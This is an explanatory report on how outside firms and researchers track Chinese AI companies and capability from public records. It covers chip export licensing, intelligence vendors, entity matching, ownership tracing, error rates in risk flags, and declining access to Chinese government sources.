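# Tracking Chinese AI from abroad: techno-economic intelligence firms and the limits of outside monitoring

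## What outsiders want to know about Chinese AI, and who does the looking

Techno-economic intelligence is the analysis of a country's companies, technology, funding and research for people who make security or investment decisions. For Chinese AI, it draws mostly on open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is material that is public or for sale, such as company registrations, research papers, patents and notices of government purchases. Governments do some of the work themselves and buy much of it from specialist firms. Investors buy it too. The demand comes from a handful of decisions that tend to go badly when the people making them are wrong about who is building AI in China and how well.

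### The decisions

Export licences are currently the best documented case. Until January 2026 the US Commerce Department presumed that it would refuse any application to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Since then it has judged applications case by case, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the results. By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 chips (H200s and a comparable AMD product) out of more than 3.4 million that the two makers had asked to sell. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports these figures and the allotments for the best-known buyers: 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

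All four are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. According to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, the Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025. It named the other three in February 2026, withdrew that list, and named them again in June, after the approvals. The largest of the four allotments therefore went to the only company whose listing was already settled. A listing does not itself forbid exports, and officials may have had their reasons, but they clearly did not approve Tencent's allotment for lack of information about the company.

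Nvidia's applications also named two more obscure buyers, Maginfra and New Matrix. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, calls them "fake companies", and New York Times reporters who visited their addresses found empty offices. These details come from Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), a much weaker source than the news agencies. An empty office does not prove that a company is a front, but a licensing officer would want to know about it before approving a licence.

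Takeovers raise similar questions. A ministry reviewing a foreign fund's bid for a European AI start-up has to find out who is behind the fund. The EU also wants its members to screen outbound investment in sensitive Chinese industries. In the South China Morning Post's *The Dutch software company that could shape EU-China relations for decades*, Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, concedes that "neither EU nor member states are actually monitoring outbound investment". Francesca Ghiretti, a specialist in European economic security, says in the article that most member states don't have the data and don't know how to gather it. She adds that governments are also reluctant to share the data they do have, a problem that software can't solve.

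A private fund buying a minority stake asks much the same questions, but its concern is that it may struggle to sell its shares if Washington later blacklists the company.

The last decision, how governments and AI companies plan their spending, is vaguer and probably the most expensive. They base their plans on how soon they expect a Chinese system to match the best American one. Analysts express this as a capability lag, the time one group's model takes to match a score another group's model has already reached. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put the lag at roughly three to six months, using public ratings that rank models by head-to-head comparison. That estimate dates from May 2025 and should not be treated as current. The study also gives a historical example of how bad estimates can waste money. American leaders in the 1950s feared a "missile gap" with the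 Soviet Union because of inaccurate data, and President Johnson admitted in 1967 that "We were building things we didn't need to build."

### Links and capability

These decisions involve two kinds of question that are worth keeping separate. Questions about links concern who owns, funds or supplies whom, such as who is behind New Matrix or whether Tencent sells to the army. Questions about capability concern how good a system is and what comes next.

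Outsiders can answer questions about links from public records far better than questions about capability. A link usually leaves a document behind, such as a shareholder registration, a contract or a patent with two names on it, which an analyst can find, cite and show to a doubtful colleague. No registry records how well a model writes code, so the analyst has to infer it from papers, purchases or tests, and any of those inferences can be wrong. Predicting what a laboratory will release next year is harder still, since the laboratory may not know either.

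Datenna, a Dutch firm that sells data on Chinese organisations, warns that hundreds of them have near-identical names, and that analysts often have to trace three or four layers of holding companies and nominee shareholders to find the real connection. Working through these layers is most of the work of building a company profile. A missing record is only weak evidence that no link exists.

The firm also claims to judge capability. Datenna's *Commissioned research on China's technology and industrial base* describes a method of comparing research output, patents and procurement notices, which are published calls for bids or contract awards, to estimate how far a technology has moved from the laboratory to the field. In one case, on ceramic materials for high-power lasers, it lists 32 purchase records from 2019 to 2024, including 17 contracts in 2024 alone, all from defence-industrial buyers,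 and concludes that demand had moved towards practical use. Seventeen contracts is not many, but the reasoning is sound for a laser part, because repeated orders from weapons makers suggest that they have a use for it. The same reasoning works badly for AI models. A hospital's order for a chatbot shows that the hospital wanted one, but not how the chatbot compares with its American rivals, and an unreleased model will not appear in a tender at all.

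### Some terms

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer repeatedly runs text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. For the largest models, it comes from many thousands of chips like the H200. A developer can rent time on these chips in someone else's data centre, possibly in a third country, instead of owning them. Because of this loophole, the US moved on 16 November 2026 to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Counting the chips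 inside China therefore does not measure how much compute Chinese companies can use.

Most leading American developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the running model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Outsiders can then run the model on their own machines and test it for as long as they like. This is the closest they get to measuring a Chinese system directly, but it covers only the models that developers choose to release.

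A preprint is a research paper that its authors post online before other scientists have reviewed it, and most AI research first appears this way. A patent is a right, granted by a state in exchange for a public description of an invention, to stop others from using that invention for a limited period. Patents name owners and inventors, so they are good evidence of links between people and organizations, but they are poor evidence of capability because examiners check whether an invention is new and don't measure how well it works.

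### Datenna

Datenna is the main vendor in this market to use the phrase "techno-economic intelligence." Datenna (2024) advertised "unrivalled techno-economic intelligence" on China, and the podcast listing for Regulating AI's *Understanding China's AI Policy and Tech Growth with Jaap van Etten* uses the same phrase for the company. Its competitors do overlapping work under other names, such as "strategic intelligence" and "economic security."

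Jaap van Etten, Datenna's co-founder and chief executive, first went to Beijing in 2004 as a master's student from Eindhoven. He worked for the Dutch embassy as an intern, then a civil servant, and then a diplomat reporting on science and technology, according to Innovation Origins' *This will be the next Dutch tech giant*. Datenna quotes him as saying he started the company because he "watched governments make critical decisions with fundamentally incomplete information". The parent company dates from 19 May 2017 and has its registered office in Eindhoven, according to Liza's company-data listing, *Information about Datenna Holding*.

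Datenna collects Chinese registry entries, patents, grants and procurement notices, works out which records refer to the same organisation (entity resolution), and sells access to the linked data. When the South China Morning Post profiled it in 2024, it sold only to governments and did no consulting. It now also offers commissioned research by its own analysts, and its users include venture capital analysts and merger advisers as well as defence and intelligence agencies in 14 countries, including the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Taiwan.

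Datenna claims to cover more than 50 million Chinese entities, a figure outsiders cannot easily check. One Datenna listing gives 6.5 million procurement records and another gives 8.5 million, probably because one is out of date. Customers can learn very little from either total about whether the database includes the few records relevant to a given licence application.

### The other observers

Several American firms sell comparable data, each with a different focus. Strider's *About Us* describes a company founded in 2019 to address state-sponsored theft of technology and the targeted recruitment of skilled staff. It sells to large corporations, governments and universities. WireScreen's *About Us* gives the same founding year and describes a company led by David Barboza, a former New York Times reporter, with a sister company that publishes the magazine The Wire China. WireScreen is probably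 the closest of these firms to Datenna. Its *National Security & Defense* advertises ownership chains traced through six or more layers and flags for military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military research and industry. Vendors also use the term as a label for companies.

Sayari, founded in Washington in 2015, covers China and the rest of the world with ownership and trade records from more than 250 jurisdictions. Banks and manufacturers use it to check who they are dealing with. Sayari (2025) also lists the US Departments of State, Treasury and Defense and the intelligence agencies as customers.

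Kharon's work is the closest to export licensing. It specialises in the unlisted affiliates of blacklisted companies. A US rule finalised in 2025, described in Kharon's *Technology Export Control & Trade Compliance*, extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by one or more of them. A firm owned 30% by one blacklisted company and 25% by another would be covered, even though neither controls it alone. Washington suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 after trade talks with Beijing. Kharon says that nine of the ten largest semiconductor companies are its clients.

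These are the firms' descriptions of themselves, and a long list of customers doesn't show how often their warning flags are right. The firms have an incentive to find something, because a screening product that never does is hard to sell, but they also have an incentive not to flag everybody, because that wastes the customer's time.

Unlike the others, Recorded Future mainly sells intelligence on cyber threats. Its research arm, Insikt Group, releases public studies, including the one on the AI gap, and so covers AI capability in more depth than the ownership databases do.

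Chip analysts start from hardware. TechInsights, a Canadian company, takes chips apart and examines the circuits. In 2023 it opened a new Huawei phone and found a processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, using a more advanced process than many in Washington thought SMIC could use at scale. SemiAnalysis sells research and models of the chip and data-centre industry, and publishes some of this work for free in a newsletter. Chip makers, investors and governments read both companies' work.

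Research institutes mostly publish for free. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studies AI and national security and translates Chinese documents. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin has analysts for AI, semiconductors and hacking, according to its *Digital China*. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in Canberra is known for trackers that compare countries' output of highly cited research. Epoch AI focuses less on China. It collects data on AI models from all countries, including the compute used to train them, and is one of the few sources that list Chinese and American models in the same table.

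Two government bodies test the models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published evaluations of DeepSeek's models. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Neither investigates who owns a Chinese company, so someone who also needs that information has to look in the ownership databases, which don't include model tests.

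### Is the gap an "open-source problem"?

Observers disagree about how much of what outsiders don't know is publicly available. Datenna, which sells analysis of public sources, is optimistic and calls the intelligence gap on China "an open-source problem". It says the networks are on the public record, but the sources are in Chinese, scattered over hundreds of government websites, and too numerous for any team to read by hand. Van Etten has argued that Beijing is open about its aims. In Datenna's *The emergence of China's smart state*, he recalls that when he was a diplomat the Chinese "were clear about the technologies they wanted to incorporate into their military".

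Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for his ChinAI newsletter and does not sell a database, reached a similar position. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, recorded around 2021, he describes finding a 500-page book on China's AI strategy while researching a report at Oxford. The technology company Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank had written it. Few Western analysts had digested this or many similar texts, so he started emailing translated chapters to colleagues. In the other direction, his host, Michael Chui, says the institute's English reports appear on Chinese social media well before its own official translation is ready. Ding thought the gap was closing a little, and credited translations by CSET and others. Machine translation has improved enormously since then, which weakens the argument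 about language, but analysts still have to find the records and connect them.

The contrary view is that what matters most never gets published. Companies have no duty to describe their unreleased models or disclose what they cost to train. Smugglers file false paperwork or none, and armies classify their most sensitive contracts. Some support for this view comes from the optimists. Datenna tells clients in its description of its research service that coverage "may be limited" for "actors with sparse public documentation", and these are often the actors a defence ministry cares about. Recorded Future went through the available budgets and could estimate only with low confidence that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research. The public record is also shrinking, and MERICS published a report in February 2024 on how much harder it had become to get information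 out of China.

The missile gap is also a difficult case for the optimists, because reliable figures came around 1961 from a secret satellite photography programme rather than from a closer reading of Soviet publications.

The chip licences fit neither view neatly. Pentagon officials had put Tencent's alleged military ties on a public list well before the approvals, so anyone could look them up. The number of chips Tencent had permission to buy was in confidential American files, and it became public only because Mast used a legal power to release it. Nobody could have worked it out from Chinese registries, however good their software. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported on the day of the release that it was still unclear how many chips had reached China.

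## Building a profile of a Chinese company from public records

An export-licence application typically gives an English company name, an address and a stated use for the goods. The licensing officer has to find the Chinese company behind the name, then its owners, patents and customers. Datenna's *Decisions about China deserve better data* divides this work into six steps: collect the records, match them, identify the owner, link the company to patents and contracts, label the risks, and assess the result. Datenna illustrates the steps with an unnamed AI software company in Shenzhen, founded in 2019, with 240 employees, 47 patents and three procurement contracts. Datenna rates the company a "critical" risk and recommends an export-control review.

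Other firms work in much the same order. *The WireScreen Investigative Playbook* (Barboza, 2026) tells reporters to match the company's English name to an official Chinese identifier, trace the owners, and then look at the people and companies around them. The main difference is that Datenna's sequence ends with a rating, while the playbook's ends with reporters downloading, archiving and citing the original filing. Barboza, who runs a data platform himself, writes that such platforms point to connections but original documents prove them.

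### Where the records come from

Company registrations come mainly from the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System (NECIPS), a government website where companies publish their registration details, shareholders and annual reports. Sayari's *China Search Tips* calls it the country's central corporate registry. But Datenna's *The intelligence gap on China is an open-source problem* lists "No central registry" as an obstacle and adds that China has no equivalent of Companies House, the British register.

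China does have a national system, as Sayari says, but Datenna has a point that it is hard to use. An analyst can look up one company in NECIPS, in Chinese, but can't easily list every company a given ministry owns, so firms copy the records into their own databases. Foreign users also find it increasingly hard to reach Chinese government sites at all.

QCC, the international service of the Chinese data company Qichacha, draws on NECIPS, court rulings, enforcement cases and patent records, but does not cover public institutions. Many Chinese universities and state laboratories are public institutions, so a user could find a university's AI spin-off on QCC but not the university itself.

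The later steps need other records as well:

| Step | Main records |
|---|---|
| Match | Identity codes and Chinese legal names in NECIPS; separate registers for public institutions |
| Identify the owner | Shareholder lists, capital contributions and annual reports in NECIPS; the Commerce Ministry's database of overseas investments |
| Relate | Filings since 1984 at the patent office (CNIPA); tenders and awards on government and military portals; grants from the National Natural Science Foundation and the science ministry |
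| Label | Foreign blacklists; stated business purposes; investments by military-civil fusion funds |
| Assess | All of the above, plus court rulings and company websites |

### Which company is it?

Every legal entity in China has a unified social credit code of 18 characters, mostly digits. Topograph, a company-data service, gives 9144030071526726XG as an example. The first character, 9, marks a business registration; a public university's code would start with 1. The second character gives the type of entity, and the next six give the place of registration (440300 is Shenzhen). The next nine identify the organisation. The last is a check character, calculated from the others, which exposes most typing errors. A company keeps its code when it changes its name, so two records with the same code almost certainly concern the same company, even if the names differ.

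After the code, the best identifier is the Chinese legal name, according to Sayari. English names are unreliable because companies don't register all of them. But many of the documents that analysts most want to connect have no code. Most US blacklists give only English names, and a published Chinese patent normally identifies its applicant by name and address. Analysts have to match these documents by name, and Chinese company names are prone to false matches.

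Chinese company names can be hard to tell apart because most of their parts are generic. A typical name consists of a place, a trade name, an industry and a legal form, and the law requires the industry to be included. Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) describes a satellite-communications company that calls itself Harxon in English. Its legal name, 深圳市华信天线技术有限公司, breaks down into Shenzhen City, Huaxin, Antenna Technology, and Co., Ltd. Only "Huaxin" is distinctive, and only slightly, since the same two characters appear in the Chinese name of CEFC China Energy, an oil conglomerate. Names are even harder to tell apart in Latin letters, because 华信, 华新 and 华鑫 are all written "Huaxin".

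Software that matches companies by trade name will therefore link unrelated ones, while relying on English names will miss real matches, since translating "Huaxin" won't produce "Harxon". Missing that match would matter because Harxon's majority owner is Beijing BDStar, which the US government put on its export blacklist in May 2024 over the balloon that crossed the United States the year before.

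Sayari's *Entity Resolution* describes how the firm's software links records of the same entity at scale. The software first groups records that share something, such as a name or address, because comparing every record with every other would take too long. It then compares pairs within each group and links those that meet its rules. If record 1 matches record 2, and 2 matches 3, it treats all three as one entity.

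Linking records in a chain can go wrong even when each pair seems to match. In Sayari's example, one John Doe has a Washington address and a date of birth. A second has the same address and a phone number, and a third has that phone number but a different date of birth. Linking all three produces one man with two dates of birth, but the records probably describe a father and son. Sayari then splits the group wherever strong identifiers or birth years conflict. It also keeps a weaker category, "possibly same as", for records that probably belong together. Sayari's *Best practices for entity disambiguation using public records* advises keeping doubtful cases separate but possibly linked. Datenna instead attaches a confidence score to each match. Either approach works if the analyst tells the reader which matches are doubtful. A company profile with no doubtful records should make a reader suspicious.

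The best public evidence on how often matching fails comes from sanctions data. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested software on about 755,000 pairs of records from 293 sources, most of which analysts had judged by hand. A rule-based matcher found 99.4% of the true matches, but about one in six of the matches it declared was false. It scored two men named Khalid Mehmood on a Pakistani list at 0.98, close to the maximum, although they have different fathers and identity numbers. The best language model did much better, scoring 99.0% on a measure that accounts for both missed and false matches.

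That result is weak evidence about Chinese companies, though. Only 0.4% of the names in the data are in Chinese, Japanese or Korean script, and a third of the pairs are automatic matches that raise all the scores. The language models also made their characteristic mistakes when matching names across scripts, which is necessary for linking a US blacklist to a Chinese registry.

### Finding the owner

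A Chinese company's registration usually names its direct shareholders, even if the company is private, which is more than many American states require. It doesn't name the shareholders' own shareholders, so the analyst has to look up each one in turn until the chain reaches a person or a government body. Vendors disagree about how hard ownership is to trace because they are describing different parts of this system. Barboza (2025) claims in *China's Corporate Records* that China has more detailed and transparent ownership records than almost any other country, including the United States, while Datenna describes ownership there as "Opacity by design".

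Suppose a state body holds 60% of company A, A holds 55% of B, and B holds 51% of C. The state's economic share of C is the product of these stakes, 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.51 = 0.168, or 16.8%. If C paid out 100 yuan and each company passed on its part, about 17 yuan would reach the state. But the state can outvote A's other shareholders, A can outvote B's, and B can outvote C's, so in practice the state can choose who runs C.

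C would not count as state-controlled under a rule that requires an economic share of 25% or 50%, but it would under a rule that requires a majority stake at every link. The economic share shrinks as the chain gets longer, even if control does not. After ten links of 51% each, the owner at the top has about 0.1% of the economic value and still controls the company at the bottom.

The US rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies applies link by link, rather than by multiplying stakes along the chain. A company that a blacklisted firm half owns falls under the rule itself, and its own holdings then count too. If a blacklisted company sat at the top of the example chain, the rule would cover C in spite of the 16.8%. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule depends on ownership and not control, so other kinds of influence don't count. If a blacklisted company held 40% of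 the shares and had the right to appoint most of the board, it would effectively run the business, but the rule wouldn't automatically cover that business. The rule is not currently in force, because the Commerce Department has extended its suspension to 10 January 2027.

Nominee shareholders distort both calculations. A nominee holds shares on paper for somebody else under a private agreement that the registry doesn't show. If A registers 20 of its 55 percentage points in B under an employee's name, the record shows A with only 35%. The calculated state share of C drops from 16.8% to 10.7%, which is wrong but still shows a connection. The control test fails completely, because A no longer appears to hold a majority of B, so C looks private. The control test is therefore more vulnerable to false records, even though it is the better test when the records are accurate.

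According to Barboza, an owner who is a "24-year-old with no other business footprint" may be a nominee. That clue may work well for trading companies, but many AI start-ups have a 24-year-old founder. He also recommends comparing companies' phone numbers, addresses and managers, and checking whether a company appeared just after a blacklisting. Dates and managers are probably the stronger clues, since agents who register companies in bulk may use one address for many unrelated clients.

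A more ordinary problem is that Chinese records don't always give ownership percentages. For *Identifying High-Risk Entities Owned By “Chinese Military Companies” on Section 1237*, Sayari started with 31 companies that the Pentagon had named as Chinese military companies and used 2020 records to trace their holdings down three layers. It found more than 25,000 entities but could show majority ownership for just over 600. That figure is a minimum, because where percentages were missing, Sayari calculated them from the sums invested if it could and otherwise dropped the relationship. Over a third of the 600 have names entirely different from their parents', including a Beijing hotel wholly owned by China Telecommunications, so a search by name would have missed them.

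### Patents, contracts and the military label

Once the owners are clear, the analyst looks for patents and contracts. Datenna's sample company has applied for patents with a defence research institute and has 18.7 million yuan of military contracts. Either fact would interest a licensing officer, but both depend on matching the records to the right company, because patents and many award notices give names but no codes. A false match here is particularly damaging because it adds a specific, citable document to the wrong company's file. Before relying on a document, an analyst should check the applicant's address and the date, since a company may have changed hands after a joint patent.

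Companies rarely advertise that they take part in military-civil fusion. In Sayari's set of 25,000 holdings, ten had the phrase in their names and four mentioned it in their business purposes. Sayari considers this consistent with the policy, which works through civilian companies. The Pentagon similarly says the policy gives China's army access to technology from organisations "that appear to be civilian entities". OpenSanctions, the sanctions database behind the matching test, reproduces that text with the list of Chinese military companies.

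That may well be true, but it makes the label hard for a company to refute, because an open military tie and the lack of one both fit the theory.

In practice, vendors infer the label from connections. Sayari looks for blacklisted owners and for investment from military-civil fusion funds. In one case, a blacklisted company owned nearly 70 others, none of which was on a list. WireScreen advertises in *Explore China's companies, investments, and connections* that its flags spread through investments, locations, managers and "even customers". An owner's military ties are clearly relevant to a subsidiary, but a customer's are much less relevant to its supplier, which may only be selling paper to a missile factory.

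C4ADS (2022), a non-profit research group in Washington, analysed disclosures by more than 70,000 Chinese companies, universities and civil society organisations and found that the state deals with them through "exceedingly complex, diversified, and politicized" networks. If connections to the state are that common, labelling a company as state-connected doesn't distinguish it much from others.

Datenna studied China's "Little Giants", smaller specialised companies that the government has singled out for support, and put a defence label on 868 of them. It could confirm joint patent filings with units of the Chinese army for only 14. The other 854 may have other ties, such as contracts or a shared owner, so the label isn't necessarily wrong, but it covers everything from joint work with the Rocket Force to far weaker links. A useful profile gives the specific fact behind the label, for example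 "sold image-recognition software to a naval institute in 2023". This also helps if a government has to defend its finding in court.

### How many of the flags are right?

The last step, assessment, can also mislead when a tool screens thousands of companies at once. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 companies have real military ties, and the tool catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 288 companies, 198 of them wrongly.

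The tool finds 90 of the 100 companies with military ties and misses the other ten. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 companies without such ties, which is 198 companies. Only 90 of its 288 flags, or 31%, are therefore correct, even though both of its error rates seem low.

The figure is low because few of the companies have military ties. If 1,000 of the 10,000 did, the same tool would raise 1,080 flags and 900 of them (83%) would be right. A tool can therefore do well on defence suppliers and badly on a random set of software firms, so it matters which companies a vendor used for a demonstration.

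Somebody then has to check the flags. WireScreen estimates that checking one company for military ties takes 30 hours by ordinary methods and 15 minutes with its platform. At those rates, the 288 flags would take 8,640 hours by hand, over four years of work for one person, or 72 hours on the platform. However, searching the same database again will mostly repeat any mistake the tool made, so the checker needs a source the tool didn't use, or at least the original document.

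In December 2024 the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur reported that GTA Semiconductor, a customer of the chip-machine maker ASML, belonged to CEC, a state-owned group that the Chinese government designates as part of the arms industry. Nieuwsuur consulted both WireScreen and Datenna, according to Barboza. Agreement between the two suggests that they matched the records correctly, but both rely on the same Chinese registrations, so an error there would appear in both. The reporters also used trade data and public registries, which added more than a third vendor would have.

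### Reading a vendor's claims

Buyers choose between these platforms largely on the vendors' own figures, which no outsider audits. In August 2026 Datenna's description of its approach gave two figures for procurement records, "10M+" and "8.5M+", and two for research institutes, "27k+" and "3,000+". It also claimed data on more than 200 million people, while the description of its research service gave 79 million.

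Some of these figures may be out of date, and the smaller number of institutes may cover only those with full profiles. But the difference between 3,000 and 27,000 is too large to ignore, and a customer interested in research institutes should ask what each number includes. The same applies to Datenna's 50 million companies and WireScreen's 20 million, since one firm may include closed companies or small sole traders that the other leaves out.

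Headline numbers about risk need the same care. WireScreen (2025) announced that it had identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the affiliates rule would affect. Its detailed findings give this figure "when including closed or revoked entities", but closed companies can't receive chips, and WireScreen didn't say how many of the entities were active. It found that only about a third of the blacklisted companies had even one active subsidiary above the 50% threshold. Sayari estimated that the rule would newly cover "tens of thousands" of entities worldwide, but later in the same document wrote "thousands". Kharon (2025) also said thousands. All three firms benefit from a large number, though the rule would clearly reach far beyond the named companies on any of these counts.

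Percentages can also mislead. In a case study, Sayari advertises "95% entity resolution" from a customer's pilot, meaning that its system returned useful information for 95% of the companies screened. This measures coverage, so a system that returned information about the wrong company would score just as well. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The invented screening tool above classifies 97.9% of all companies correctly, but a tool that never flagged any company would score 99%.

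Datenna also quotes an unnamed American intelligence unit saying that one analyst using the platform can do the work of five. That could easily be true of searching, which is slow by hand, but it isn't evidence that the platform's answers are right.

No independent test of how accurately Datenna, Sayari, WireScreen or their rivals profile Chinese companies appears to be public, though government customers may have run trials without publishing the results. The closest evidence is on related software that maps suppliers. *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a 2024 Air Force assessment of three such commercial tools. They were 60% to 70% accurate, much lower than any vendor advertises, and they reported risks that didn't exist and missed some suppliers. The assessment didn't test Chinese ownership data, which may be easier to get right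 because companies have to register their shareholders but not their suppliers.

A buyer can run a better test for very little money by asking each vendor to profile 50 companies whose ties are already known from reliable documents. The sample would include civilian firms with names close to those of defence suppliers and a few firms that have recently changed their names. The buyer would withhold the known ties from the vendors, then count missed ties and false alarms separately.

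### What a complete profile leaves out

If every step goes well, the officer knows who owns the Shenzhen company, which institute shares its patents, and which military buyers have paid it, but not whether its software is any good. Another company with the same owner, the same number of patents and the same three customers could have software that is years ahead.

The profile can also mislead. An AI developer that keeps its methods secret, files few patents and sells to the public over the internet may look minor in all of these databases yet have one of the country's best models.

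## Keeping access to Chinese sources as they close

Every step in profiling a company requires access to the registry, the patent database and the tender portals. Since about 2022, that access has become harder to get, especially for people outside China.

An analyst can lose a Chinese source in four ways. The authorities may never publish it, or they may publish it and take it down later. The page may stay online in China but be inaccessible from other countries (geo-blocking). Or the page may be open to anyone, but collecting it could cause legal trouble, most likely for a colleague or contact who lives in China.

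People often lump all this together as "China is closing", but the remedies have little in common. Saving copies early helps against deletion and does nothing about a document that nobody outside a ministry has seen. Legal risk gives no visible sign, but the other problems usually do:

| What the analyst finds | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in a numbered series, or a title that other documents cite but no website carries | Never published | Search for the title on local government sites, which may quote it |
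| "Page not found" on a site that otherwise works | Deleted, or lost in a redesign | Look up the old address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of saved web pages |
| A refusal (error 403), or a web address that only Chinese servers can find | Deliberate blocking | Load the page through a connection in mainland China |
| A page that never finishes loading | Usually a poor network | Retry on other days and from Hong Kong, and see whether neighbouring sites hang too |

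When a Chinese website won't load from abroad, people tend not to check whether it also fails inside China. MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* reports that about 10% of 517 popular government websites had faults that affected Chinese visitors as well as foreign ones.

### Documents that never appear

Missingness, the pattern of gaps in a set of records, misleads when the gaps are not random. Suppose a ministry issues 100 documents about AI in one year and publishes 80 of them. The next year it issues 140 and publishes 70. An outsider sees the count fall from 80 to 70 and concludes that the ministry is losing interest in AI, although it issued 40% more documents.

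Vincent Brussee, a China scholar at Leiden University, tried to measure this in *Mitigating Missingness in Analysing Chinese Policy* (2024). He collected about 310,000 documents from more than 80 official websites between 2021 and 2023. He then looked for gaps in the documents of the State Council, China's cabinet, which numbers them in order. If outsiders can find numbers 1 to 5 and 7 to 10, they know that number 6 exists but is missing from what they have seen.

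The gaps say nothing about documents issued after the highest number that outsiders have found. For those, Brussee borrowed a solution to the "German tank problem", named after the Allied statisticians who estimated German tank production in the Second World War from serial numbers on captured tanks. Suppose an outsider has found k documents, and the highest number among them is m. That leaves m − k missing numbers, so the average gap in front of each document is (m − k)/k, which equals m/k − 1. The best guess is that one more gap of average size follows the last document:

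estimated total = m + m/k − 1

With 30 documents found and a highest number of 50, the average gap is about 0.7, so the estimated total is about 50.7. The disclosure rate is 30 divided by 50.7, or roughly 59%.

The formula assumes that documents go missing at random. If the State Council issued 60 documents and withheld the last ten, the outsider would still calculate 59%, but the true rate would be 50%. The estimate also leaves out any secret documents that carry no number in the series.

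By this method, disclosure of the State Council's top series fell from 88% in 2018 to 54.5% in 2022. A second series, from the cabinet's General Office, fell from 88% in 2020 to 75% in 2022. Brussee's earlier MERICS report with Kai von Carnap shows a smaller fall for top-level documents, from 88% in 2015 to 68% in 2022, probably because it pools the two series. The top series runs to only a few dozen documents a year, so three or four can move the rate by ten points, but a fall of more than 30 points is hard to attribute to chance. Late publication doesn't explain much of it either, since the usual delay had shrunk to 10 to 20 days. Several provinces also published less in 2022 than in earlier years, but the declines were small compared with the gains since 2008, when national disclosure rules took effect.

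Brussee used the titles cited in policy documents to find out which subjects stay hidden, since the authorities never released some of the cited documents. He compared the wording of titles he could trace with that of titles he couldn't. Words such as "transport", "agriculture" and "pensions" were typical of published documents, while "data", "strategy" and "science and technology" were typical of missing ones.

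The most important missing document for tracking AI is probably the 14th Five-Year Plan for science, technology and innovation, which covers 2021 to 2025 and which Beijing never released. Local documents, including a plan from Jiangsu province, confirm that it exists. Analysts can infer some of the national priorities from what several provincial plans have in common, but anything that appears only in Jiangsu's plan may be the province's own idea.

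Brussee's comparison can find only documents mentioned in public texts, so it probably understates how much is missing. MERICS notes that military documents hardly appear in the data, and the army's unpublished contracts are a similar gap.

### Documents that disappear

In October 2023, Brussee also retested more than 4,000 links to documents from 2021. About 80% still worked, which he summarises as nearly 20% of documents becoming unavailable within two years, but most of the failures were not clear signs of censorship. About 10% of the links failed because the website itself wouldn't load, which could mean a slow connection or a block. Another 7.7% broke when a site changed its infrastructure. Only 1.9% pointed to documents that somebody had deliberately removed.

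A website redesign can remove as much material as censorship. When the housing ministry updated its website around the end of 2021, its web managers didn't move over the old site's extensive archive of local policy documents.

Deliberate removal is rarer, but it tends to affect documents that foreigners have already used. After researchers cited local census data from Xinjiang as evidence of human rights violations, at least three local governments there took the reports down and later reposted them without the sensitive sections. A simple check for dead links would not detect the missing sections.

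Chinese courts are also publishing fewer rulings, which matters for company profiles because a lawsuit can reveal a supplier or a dispute among shareholders. According to MERICS, the number of cases published in the official database fell by 63% between 2020 and 2022. Privacy rules explain part of the fall, but most of those rules were already in place by 2016, when publication was still growing.

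### Blocked, or just slow?

The best evidence on geo-blocking comes from *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026), which tested all 13,508 government website addresses in China's official register. In November 2025, Brussee tried to load each site through home internet connections in 14 countries and territories, using Shanghai as the baseline to show which sites were simply broken. Each site got three 15-second attempts, each through a different connection. He used home connections because servers may refuse traffic from large data centres as spam, which would look like geo-blocking.

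From Shanghai, 91.3% of the sites loaded, compared with about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan and fewer than half from every other location. The Netherlands had the lowest rate, at 46.7%.

Most of the failures were probably not deliberate. Close to 40% of sites timed out when Brussee tried them from abroad. He traced one request to a provincial department in Shaanxi, which entered China quickly, bounced between routers in Huizhou, Beijing and Taiyuan, and never arrived. Time-outs cluster far from the main internet gateways, and where they occur, they affect nearly every site in the area. Politically sensitive regions such as Xinjiang and Tibet have relatively few, though one would expect more there if the aim were concealment.

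This is fairly convincing, but poor connections can also reflect official priorities. Beijing inspects government websites and fails any that are too often slow to load, but the rules don't require tests from abroad. Local officials can therefore neglect foreign visitors without hurting their careers.

Testing from the United States, Brussee found that 1,125 sites, about 8% of the total, were deliberately blocked. In most of these cases the server received the request and refused it. In others, the site's address could only be looked up through servers in China, so a foreign browser couldn't find it. Anhui province has blocked foreign visitors consistently since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court has blocked them from its Chinese-language site since September 2023. One local site in Zhejiang tells foreign visitors that it has blocked their connection because of a suspected attack,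 even on their first visit.

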